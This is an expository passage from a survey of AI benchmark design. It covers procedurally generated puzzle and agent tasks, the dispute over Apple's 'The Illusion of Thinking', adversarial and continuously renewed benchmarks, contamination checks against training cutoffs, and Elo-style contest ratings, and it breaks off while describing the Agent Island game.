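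A randomly generated puzzle may have no solution, or several. *BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 44 generated tasks, uses a constraint solver to check such puzzles. It discards those without a solution and accepts any valid answer to the rest. For example, there are 92 ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and a checker that accepted only one of them would reject the other 91. *BEYONDBENCH* also leaves out puzzles whose shortest answer would exceed the model's output limit.

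Generators make it easier to resist contamination while keeping scores comparable from year to year. If evaluators keep the program and its settings fixed and change only the seeds, this year's questions are new but should be as hard on average as last year's. The random draw adds some noise to the scores. For a model that solves half of the instances, the standard error is 10 percentage points with 25 instances and 1.6 points with 1,000. Giving every model the same instances makes comparisons more precise.

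The number of possible instances is a poor guide to their variety. Srivastava and colleagues put it above 10¹⁵ for every task, but they count combinations of settings and seeds, and two seeds can produce the same puzzle. One of their tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They count more than 10¹⁸ instances of it, with 3 to 12 disks, pegs named after letters and random starting positions. With three different letters and a fixed goal, there are only about 12 billion distinct versions. That is still enough to stop a model from relying on memorised answers, but most versions differ only in the names of the pegs.

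### Predicting difficulty from features

A new instance has no record of earlier answers from which to estimate its difficulty. Psychologists who generate items for human tests try to predict difficulty from each item's features, using the linear logistic test model. As *Mental Rotation Performance* explains, this extends the Rasch model by replacing each item's difficulty with a sum:

bᵢ = Σ qᵢⱼ ηⱼ.

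Here qᵢⱼ indicates whether item i has feature j, and ηⱼ is the difficulty that the feature adds. Suppose that in number series such as 2, 5, 8, 11, a second arithmetic operation adds 1.2 units of difficulty and fractions add 0.8. An item with both features is then 2 units harder than a basic item, so a test-taker with a 50% chance of solving a basic item would have a 12% chance of solving this one.

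The evidence for such predictions is encouraging but limited. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (Loe, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tested 11 types of number series built from five mental operations. All five operations significantly predicted difficulty, which means that each matters on average, but the five together may still not predict an item's difficulty precisely.

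*Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* used ten features to predict the difficulty of 18 item types. Three were interactions between fractions and particular operations, included because the effects of fractions and operations weren't additive. *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package* reports that 23 generated picture puzzles fitted the Rasch model, but warns against using new items in practice before checking their quality. Feature-based predictions can therefore guide item design but don't replace calibration.

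A generated AI test can tolerate larger errors in the difficulty estimates of individual items because it can use so many items. Evaluators can calibrate a difficulty setting as a whole by running many models on a sample of its items. If the difficulty of single items varies around the setting's average with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, the average difficulty of 100 new items has a standard deviation of only 0.05, which changes the expected score by about 1 percentage point.

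### Generated benchmarks for AI

Researchers used generators to test AI well before they applied them to the strongest language models. Procgen, introduced in 2020, generates video-game levels to test whether a program trained on some levels can play new ones. GSM-Symbolic turned school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Changing these details protects against memorised answers, but it leaves no more room for scores to rise if the calculation stays equally hard. One study found that templated benchmarks were no less saturated than others.

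To produce tasks hard enough for stronger models, a generator needs a setting that changes the difficulty as well as the details. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) provide more than 100 such generators in *REASONING GYM*, covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. They report that the leading models of the time struggled with the harder settings.

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models on their 44 tasks. The best model, GPT-5, solved 97.3% of the easy set, 81.7% of the medium set and 71.7% of the hard set. These sets contain different kinds of task, so the drop in scores doesn't measure the effect of a difficulty setting. Increasing the size of a single puzzle can lower scores much more. Models solved 80–90% of Sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid but fewer than 10% on a 9×9 grid.

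The researchers also argue that fixed benchmarks exaggerate reasoning ability, because models that scored above 90% on GSM8K scored only about 50% on the generated tasks. But this compares school mathematics with the researchers' hard set, which includes Sudoku and logic grids, so the gap could come entirely from the difference in difficulty.

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) gives clearer evidence that a difficulty setting works. It has 37 generated tasks on a grid, such as finding keys, pushing boxes and avoiding moving obstacles. Each has four difficulty levels, which differ in features such as grid size and the number of objects. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged across task types.

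| Agent in Berseth's tests | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.494 | 0.332 | 0.223 | 0.189 |
| PPO, trained from scratch on each task and level | 0.606 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.445 | 0.259 | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on Agentick | 0.647 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.303 |
| Mean | 0.548 | 0.334 | 0.215 | 0.173 |

All four agents do worse at each higher difficulty level, so the levels are in the right order for them. But the agents' ranking changes with difficulty. PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, beats GPT-5 mini on the easy level and loses to it on the other three. Any overall score therefore depends on how much weight each level gets.

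Berseth had no budget for the largest commercial models, so the results show that the expert level is hard for small models, but not how much room for improvement it leaves today's best ones. At the hard level, GPT-5 mini and two other small commercial models failed every attempt at five of the reasoning tasks, so those tasks couldn't rank the three models.

#### Generated research tasks

Generators can also produce much larger tasks. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a generator of tasks in which an AI agent writes parts of a machine-learning algorithm. DiscoGen selects the field, the parts to write and the datasets. It withholds some of the datasets from the agent to test whether the finished algorithm works on new data.

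DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of them belong to one of its 14 fields, training several agents together. That field has 17 datasets, and each extra dataset nearly triples the number of tasks, because the generator can use it for development, use it for the final test or leave it out. The median field has about 60,000 tasks. Because of this imbalance, Goldie and colleagues recommend sampling evenly across fields.

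The number of parts a model has to write works well as a difficulty setting. On a fixed selection of DiscoGen tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 produced a working solution in 71.3% of attempts when it had to write one part, and in 40.5% when it had to write all of them. Most of the datasets also leave room for better algorithms than people have found so far, so models can still improve after they produce a working solution.

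Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, use a setting that grows exponentially. Their 42 tasks ask a model to read, repair or write the weights of another neural network, the numbers that determine its behaviour. At level L, a task has size

v(L) = v₀ × g^L.

In one task, the model must trace "dead" neurons, which never activate, through 3 layers at level 1 and 9 at level 2. Marasini and colleagues write that this growth keeps the benchmark from saturating, but level 3 would need 27 layers and the task currently stops at 24. They ran every model only at the default level, so they haven't yet tested the claim.

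Harder levels also need new solvability checks. At the default level, 39 of the 42 tasks have a reference solution that scores at least 0.5 and clearly beats a simple method. For half of the 42, however, the reference solution uses information or methods that the tested model is not allowed to use, so it doesn't prove that the model could find a solution under the rules.

### What a longer task measures

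The easiest way to make a generated task harder is to make it longer. Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability r, its errors are independent, and one error spoils the result. Its chance of completing n steps is

rⁿ,

and the length at which it succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln r.

| Success per step, r | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Half-success length |
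|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,931 steps |

A test of single steps would barely distinguish these models, since they all score between 99% and 100%. A long task has the advantage of separating them easily, but the extra headroom reflects only differences in reliability. A model that goes from 69 steps to 6,931 has cut its per-step error rate a hundredfold but may not have learned to do anything new.

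This arithmetic also produces an apparent collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. Solving d disks takes at least 2^d − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves and squares the chance of success. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves 53% of puzzles with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and fewer than 1% with nine, even though its reliability per move stays the same. The model has to halve its error rate per move to solve puzzles with one more disk at the same success rate.

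#### Steps are not independent

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived the formula for the half-success length and then tested its assumptions. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

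The success rate per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or deliberately wrong ones. Accuracy fell somewhat even when all the earlier answers were correct, and fell further when more of them were wrong. Models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. When reasoning models had to complete all the steps in a single response, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

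*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. It reports that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers this. Changing a generator's length setting may therefore have an abrupt effect that rⁿ doesn't predict.

#### Voting and solver programs

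Changing the software around a model can extend its reach enormously. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate request for each move and repeated it until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

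1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. Small models without special training in reasoning were good enough. Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a model consistently gets one step wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. *LEAD* (2026) examines this limit in puzzles of the same kind.

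A model that can write code may not need to work through the moves of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle itself. It can write a short program that prints the moves for any number of disks. If the program is correct, adding disks tests only whether the computer has enough time and memory to run it.

Srivastava and colleagues label all ten tasks in their hard set NP-complete, a class of problems for which no known method stays fast at every size. The label is wrong for the Tower of Hanoi, whose next move follows from a simple rule. It also doesn't show that small instances are hard. Their logic formulas have at most eight true-or-false variables, so a program needs to try at most 256 combinations. Even so, GPT-5 failed 28% of the hard set in results that include tool use. Without tools, its overall accuracy fell by 16.8%.

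Larger problems aren't always harder. In cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for the digits of a sum, one openly released model's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, possibly because longer words provide more clues. Test designers should therefore measure success at each setting before treating it as a level of difficulty.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a dispute about generated puzzles reached the general press. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checkers Jumping (swapping two rows of pieces) and Blocks World (restacking blocks). The tests used 25 attempts per puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of output.

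Accuracy fell to nearly zero above a certain size in every puzzle. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping did not help. The paper concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

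#### Unsolvable puzzles

In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted them as failures. In their revised paper, they keep only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and argue that their main finding stands because the models mostly failed once there were three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle needs only 11 moves.

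*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with solvable puzzles and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat that held three.

A boat that holds four people makes the puzzle easy at any size. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and the player repeats this until everyone is across. This method never separates an actor from their agent, and it takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, there is no simple pattern to repeat, and very few sequences work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor way to set difficulty, even among the solvable puzzles.

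#### Output limits

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens or stopped early to avoid a very long answer. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, a puzzle with 12 disks needs roughly 41,000 tokens and one with 13 disks needs about 82,000, more than the 64,000 limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

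The token limit can't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. The final list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently from about eight disks. They ran only ten trials per size, but failures this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

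#### Faulty reasoning or accumulated slips?

Another explanation is that the models had the right method but occasionally made mistakes in carrying it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disk labels shuffled to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the decline matched a formula for how small random errors accumulate.

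A constant error rate, the simplest version of this explanation, doesn't fit Apple's results well. If a model solved five disks (31 moves) 95% of the time, the same error rate per move would give it 66% on eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% on eight disks and collapsed at nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but after fewer than 50 with 12, so its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes and long histories both make further errors more likely, which may explain the rise.

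Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and most attempts succeeded in fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran few trials, and a model could have memorised this famous program. Shojaee and colleagues barred tools because they wanted to test whether a model can carry out logical steps itself, which a memorised program doesn't show.

Together, the results support a narrower conclusion than the original paper's. Reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure by hand, even when they had the instructions. This weakness isn't evidence that they couldn't work out the procedure, and we can infer little from it about the much stronger models of late 2026.

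Recording the first wrong move would have made the original test more informative. A model that gets each move right 98% of the time would complete all 255 moves in only 0.6% of attempts, but the position of its first error would still show how reliable it is.

### Training on the generator

A new seed prevents a model from reciting a memorised answer, but the developer can still train the model on the same generator. Many generators are built for training. Reasoning Gym serves both training and testing, RLVE makes its problems harder as a model improves, and *TRON* (2026) adds 520 generators of visual puzzles. If a benchmark's generator is public, developers can therefore use it to produce practice problems and mark the answers automatically.

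Berseth measured how much such practice can help. Each Agentick task has a reference program that plays well enough to provide demonstrations. Berseth trained Qwen3.5-4B on 250,000 examples of what these programs did in a given position. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the reference program, the model's score rose from 0.023 to 0.447 when it answered directly and from 0.228 to 0.444 when it reasoned first.

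The second comparison is the fairer measure of the gain, because the untrained model could hardly play without reasoning. In that comparison, training nearly doubled the model's score and put it, with only 4 billion parameters, well ahead of GPT-5 mini, which had no such training and scored 0.309. The overall ranking mostly reflects which model had this training. On the tasks that require adapting to new rules or noisy information, GPT-5 mini still led by 0.437 to 0.350.

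Agentick keeps separate seeds for training and testing, but it derives the test seeds from the names of the tasks and levels by a published formula. Anyone can therefore generate the exact test levels and train on them. Fixed public seeds make results easy to reproduce, but they turn a generator back into a fixed test. Drawing new seeds after a model is finished would prevent this, though the model could still benefit from training on other levels from the same generator.

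Srivastava and colleagues accept practice of this kind. They claim protection only against memorised instances and regard learning a general method from similar problems as the skill they want to measure. That is reasonable if the score describes performance on those tasks, but it is a problem when people read the score as evidence of general reasoning, or compare a model trained on similar problems with last year's model that wasn't.

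Evaluators can test how far the benefit extends by holding back whole families of tasks instead of only seeds. Goldie and colleagues did this with DiscoGen when they used another model to improve an agent's instructions, working from 1, 5, 10 or 30 generated tasks. Going from 1 task to 30 raised the share of working solutions from 69.9% to 75.2% on new tasks from the same fields, and from 65.0% to 72.3% in fields that the process had never used. These gains came from improving the instructions without training the model itself.

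## Benchmarks renewed with new questions

Some benchmarks get new questions from outside sources rather than from a generator. A generator can replace every question before each test, but all its questions come from one program, and developers can train on that program's output. Maintainers who use outside sources may renew the test on a schedule with material that appeared after the models were trained, such as problems from last month's programming contests. They may also use adversarial collection, in which people write questions that the best current models get wrong. Both methods limit leaks but can change how hard the test is.

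### Writing questions that a model fails

Adversarial benchmarking became a shared project with a web platform that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, introduced after GLUE, a popular set of language tests, had saturated within a year. One of its first tasks was natural language inference, which means judging whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. A round works as follows:

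1. A worker receives a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and writes a statement that fits the label but might mislead the model.
2. The model answers at once, so the worker can see whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If the model is wrong, other people check that the worker's label is right.
4. The organisers train a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and start the next round against it.

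Dynabench's inference task built on three earlier rounds, known as ANLI. Models that scored above 90% on older inference tests scored no higher than 50% on the second and third of these rounds. Across Dynabench's first four tasks, people wrote about 268,000 examples, and 33% to 44% of them, depending on the task, were confirmed model errors. In the hate-speech task, later rounds were harder for the models they targeted, while each retrained model made fewer errors than the last.

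Kiela and colleagues advise testing models on every round of questions, perhaps giving the oldest less weight, because a model that overcomes its newest weakness may lose an earlier skill.

The questions become more expensive to collect as models improve, because each usable question takes more attempts. In the later ANLI rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a confirmed error. Collecting 1,000 usable questions takes about 3,000 attempts if one in three succeeds, but 10,000 if one in ten does. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary inference tests. Kiela and colleagues argue that the questions could still be good value if they stay useful for longer. *Dynatask* (2022), which describes a later framework for creating such tasks, mentions that a language model can save effort by helping people write the misleading examples.

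### The advantage of not being the target

Selecting questions that one model fails makes that model look worse than equally good rivals. Suppose models A, B and C would each solve 80% of the questions that workers might write, and the organisers keep only questions that A fails. A then scores 0%. If B has a different design and fails half of these questions, it scores 50%. If C was trained on much the same data as A and fails 80% of them, it scores 20%. These equally good models get very different scores, mostly because of how closely each resembles A.

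The same bias can look like progress. If B comes out a year after A, its score of 50% seems to be a large improvement, even though B is no better than A.

Kiela and colleagues suggest putting several models with different designs in the loop. In the example, if A also solves half of the questions that B fails, a test made up equally of questions that A fails and questions that B fails would give both models 25%, making the comparison between them fair. But a new model that solves half of each set would score 50%, so it would still have an advantage over A and B. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot account for models that don't exist yet.

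Today's models also pose a problem because their answers vary between runs. Suppose a model always solves half of the candidate questions and solves each of the others 60% of the time. All the questions it fails come from the second group, so it would score about 60% if it tried them again. Organisers should therefore rerun the target model on the finished test instead of counting its score as zero.

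### Collecting questions on a schedule

Replacing questions on a schedule avoids choosing them because one particular model gets them wrong. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of 1,000 questions in six areas, including mathematics, reasoning and data analysis. Many of the questions come from recent material that also supplies the answer, so a program can mark the responses without a human or AI judge. In one task, a program adds misspellings to the abstract of a new research paper, and the model has to restore the original text.

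LiveBench's maintainers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, and so the whole test every six months. They mainly replace the oldest and easiest tasks. They publish new questions only after a month, so about a sixth of the test is private at any time. In June 2024, they withdrew a reasoning task because the automatic marking program could misread the models' answers.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Thousands of contestants have already tried each problem, which helps to expose unclear wording. A model's program must pass every test for a problem, and there are more than 18 tests per problem on average. Old problems stay in the benchmark, but each has a publication date, so evaluators can limit a model's score to problems published after its training data ended.

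This makes the usable test much smaller than the full one. Only 175 of the 1,055 problems in the latest public release were new. For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points on the full set and 3.8 on the new problems.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) does the same for software repair. The team started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They kept those that resolved a reported problem and came with tests, then used a language model to work out how to install each project. A task was valid if at least one test failed before the human repair, all the failing tests passed after it, and the repair broke no other test. This left 21,336 tasks, of which the first version of the benchmark used 294. The maintainers run every model in the same simple scaffold.

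These checks show that the human repair passes, but not that the task description gives a model enough information to find an acceptable repair. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on human ratings of SWE-bench tasks to predict whether a task's description is clear and its tests are fair. Its predictions about clarity were right in 79% of 413 cases, while always guessing the most common label would have been right in 80%. Its predictions about fairness were right in 67%, compared with 56% for always guessing the most common label. Automatic collection is practical to repeat every month, but its quality checks are much weaker than a careful human review.

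### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Dated questions also help detect leaks. A model that does much better on problems from before its training cutoff, the date its training data end, has probably seen some of them. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek coding model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. Mistral's coding model Codestral scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

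The newer problems could also be harder, as systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench* points out, but greater difficulty alone should lower every model's scores at the same time. GPT-4o's scores dropped later than those of DeepSeek's models, in line with its later cutoff, and GPT-4 Turbo's did not change significantly. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly steady.

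A leak is by far the better explanation for the fall in DeepSeek's model from 60% to almost zero. A two-month window has only about 40 LeetCode problems, which gives a standard error of about 8 points for a model that solves half of them, but chance can't explain a fall that large. Codestral's drop of 8.2 points is less conclusive. The standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points even if the study's 612 problems were split evenly between the two periods, and a modest rise in difficulty could explain part of the drop.

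White and colleagues cite a related finding that, among Codeforces problems published before the models' training cutoff, the models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub. Memorisation could explain this. Another possible explanation is that people post solutions to easy problems more often.

A comparison model that has seen neither set of problems can separate the two explanations, as it does for paraphrased questions. If the comparison model scores 5 points lower on the newer problems and the tested model scores 15 points lower, the other 10 points suggest a leak. This result depends on accurate cutoff dates. Developers may use newer material in later stages of training, which would raise scores on the supposedly unseen problems and hide part of the leak.

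Comparing scores across two different benchmarks gives weaker evidence. AI Productivity notes that several models tie at about 80% on SWE-bench Verified but are nearly six points apart on SWE-rebench, and suggests that the difference reveals how some of them got their scores. But SWE-rebench had only 57 tasks that month, so that gap is three or four tasks.

### How new questions move the scale

SWE-rebench also shows how far scores can move when the questions change. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports the February 2026 results, and an earlier AI-Radar report covers January. The table shows five models that appear in both.

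| Model | January, 48 tasks | February, 57 tasks | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |

A new model that scored 60% on the February tasks would look better than Claude Opus 4.6 did in January, even though Opus scored 5 points higher on those same February tasks.

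The February tasks may have been easier, but the maintainers also changed the procedure. According to AI Productivity, they replaced a limit of 80 steps with a limit on the amount of text and removed worked demonstrations. The rise might also be due to chance, because with so few tasks the standard error of the difference between two months is nearly 10 points, and an easy set of tasks would raise every model's score. To find out which explanation is right, the maintainers would have to rerun the January tasks under the new rules, much as the US reading survey did in 1988 to explain its implausible drop.

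Published error margins can omit this uncertainty. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists standard errors of about 1 to 2 points. These errors must describe variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, because the choice of 48 tasks alone adds an error of up to 7 points.

Benchmark maintainers have used four remedies to keep scores comparable:

| Remedy | Used by | Main cost or weakness |
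|---|---|---|
| Retesting old models on the new questions | LiveBench, SWE-rebench | Expensive, and impossible once a developer withdraws a model |
| Keeping some of the old questions | LiveBench | The old questions are public and may have leaked |
| Drawing on the same sources with the same filters | LiveCodeBench, SWE-rebench | Cheap, but the sources themselves may change |
| Fixed difficulty bands | LiveCodeBench | Cheap, but depends on how consistently the contest sites rate their problems |

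Retesting is the most reliable method because it corrects comparisons between models for changes in both the questions and the procedure. LiveBench limits the work by keeping only 40 to 50 models, with about two versions of each model family. At 200 questions per model, that still means up to 10,000 answers a month. Software tasks cost more. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a cost of $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5, so five attempts at 57 tasks would cost about $370 for that one model. Removing old models saves money but removes the direct links between scores from distant years.

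Model rankings change less when an update keeps old questions than when it replaces them all. White and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.997 between successive versions of LiveBench, but the first update added 90 questions and the second replaced 132, so each kept about nine in ten questions. The models also ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The average score of the models included in every version fell by about 1.2%, so the new questions were slightly harder for them.

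Averaging scores across difficulty bands keeps a change in the mix of problems from changing the overall score. In LiveCodeBench's results, GPT-4o solved 88.3% of the easy problems, 33.2% of the medium ones and 4.2% of the hard ones. Its overall score, 41.9%, is the average of those three figures. If every problem counted equally, GPT-4o would score 55% on a set with 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard problems, but only 37% on one with 25%, 40% and 35%. Averaging across bands can't correct for a site that starts labelling harder problems as "easy".

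### When the updates stop

A renewed benchmark becomes fixed once its maintainers stop adding questions. LiveCodeBench released six versions in quick succession, but in July 2026 its newest public problems still dated from April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. A model with a later training cutoff may have seen any of the public problems during training. Vals AI has archived its LiveCodeBench leaderboard.

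The public file of language questions from LiveBench (2024) last changed in April 2025. But AIGazine reports that the maintainers overhauled the benchmark around New Year 2026, and they may have kept the newer questions private. *Position*, a 2026 paper on claims of record performance, found 58 models and seven categories on the updated leaderboard, one more category than at launch.

Tasks can also stop working between updates, especially if they use live websites. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 recorded failures of AI agents. On AssistantBench, whose tasks use the open web, 5 of 23 failures came from broken tasks, for example because a search engine no longer worked or a page required visitors to prove they were human. None of the 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks records inside a business program, came from broken tasks.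 The samples are small, but maintainers of live tasks have to check old tasks as well as add new ones. Dong and colleagues recommend giving every version of the tasks, the environment and the grading program its own label, so that readers can trace such changes.

### Does renewal raise the ceiling?

New questions from the same source and difficulty bands can replace leaked ones, but they don't leave more room for scores to rise. The record on LiveCodeBench rose from 23.6% to 91.7%, according to Codesota's *LiveCodeBench*, which counts each record on the latest set of problems available at the time. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench* lists a top score of 93.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max. Leaks may have raised some of the latest scores, since the problems are old, but most of the rise is probably because models got better at programming. When building the benchmark, Jain and colleagues deliberately left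 out problems that were too hard for the models of the time, many of which would be more useful today than another set of easy ones.

To raise its difficulty, LiveBench retires its easiest tasks and aims for a success rate of 30% to 70% among the top models. Its best score still rose from 64.7% in 2024 to 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 after the overhaul. The harder questions left room for higher scores but did not separate the best models. The top three scored within one point of each other, less than the 1.3-point standard error for such a score on 1,000 questions. This fits the near-maximum saturation rating that Akhtar and colleagues gave the benchmark.

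Renewal prevents results like the one on SWE-bench Verified, a fixed benchmark on which Vals AI lists a top score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. The model failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's audit had implied were faulty. SWE-rebench seems to leave more room for improvement. In January, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own coding tool solved 70.8% of the 48 tasks at least once in five attempts, leaving 14 unsolved. Without a human review, nobody knows how many of those 14 are hard and how many have the same faults as tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

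Adversarial collection can keep a benchmark difficult as models improve, since each round starts from what the latest model gets wrong. It works only while people can find those errors and agree on the right answers. Kiela and colleagues describe a reading-comprehension study in which valid questions took longer to write when the target model was stronger, and other people found the questions harder to answer. They expected trained linguists to replace casual workers as the easy errors disappeared. That shift would make each question more expensive and leave fewer people able to check it.

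## Ratings from contests between models

Adversarial benchmarks need people who can find a model's mistakes, and this gets harder as models improve. A contest between models needs no question writers, because each model is tested against the others. When a stronger model joins, the test becomes harder for all the others. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes games as a proving ground "where difficulty scales with the level of competition".

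### From wins to ratings

A contest produces only wins, losses and draws. The usual way to turn them into a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, which began with Zermelo's work on chess tournaments and which Bradley and Terry later developed independently, as *CoArena* (2026) recounts. It gives each player a positive strength γ and sets the chance that player i beats player j to

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

A player with a strength of 3 therefore beats a player with a strength of 1 three times in four. A program looks for the strengths that make all the recorded results most likely, usually counting a draw as half a win. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so analysts convert them to the logarithmic Elo scale, familiar from chess, with R = 400 log₁₀ γ. The chance of a win is then

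p = 1 / (1 + 10^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400).

The Elo formula is the Rasch curve with an opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty. A 400-point gap gives the higher-rated player odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and an 800-point gap gives odds of 100 to 1, or 99%.

The original Elo system adjusts ratings after every game instead of fitting them all together. The winner gains K(1 − p) points, where p is the winner's predicted chance of winning, and the loser loses the same number. With K = 32, the value used in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025), a player rated 1200 who beats one rated 1400 gains about 24 points.

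Contests still have a ceiling problem when one player is far ahead. If there are no draws, the standard error of the Elo gap between two players after n games is about 174 / √(np(1 − p)), where p is the stronger player's probability of winning, so the error grows as p approaches 1.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's chance of winning | Standard error after 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35 points |
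| 200 | 76% | 41 points |
| 400 | 91% | 60 points |
| 800 | 99% | 175 points |

If two players are 800 points apart, the stronger one has a 37% chance of winning all 100 games, in which case the best-fitting gap is infinite. It would take about 2,550 games to measure this gap as precisely as 100 games measure the gap between equal players. If each player had 50 games against an opponent rated halfway between them, instead of 100 games against each other, the standard error would fall from 175 points to 121. A contest can therefore measure the best model well only if it includes an opponent of similar strength.

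### Agent Island

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, designed a contest specifically to resist saturation and contamination. The game resembles the reality television show *Survivor*. Seven randomly chosen models play under anonymous labels, and five rounds of elimination reduce them to two:

1. Each remaining player chooses another for a private conversation.
2. Each player makes a public pitch for staying in the game.
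3. Each player votes in secret to remove someone, and the player with the most votes leaves.
4. All seven players update their memory of the game.

The two finalists then make a last pitch, and the five eliminated players vote for the winner, so a player who survives by betraying others may need their votes.

Murphy rates the models with Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two players. A model's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of all seven players, so equal players would each win 14% of the time.

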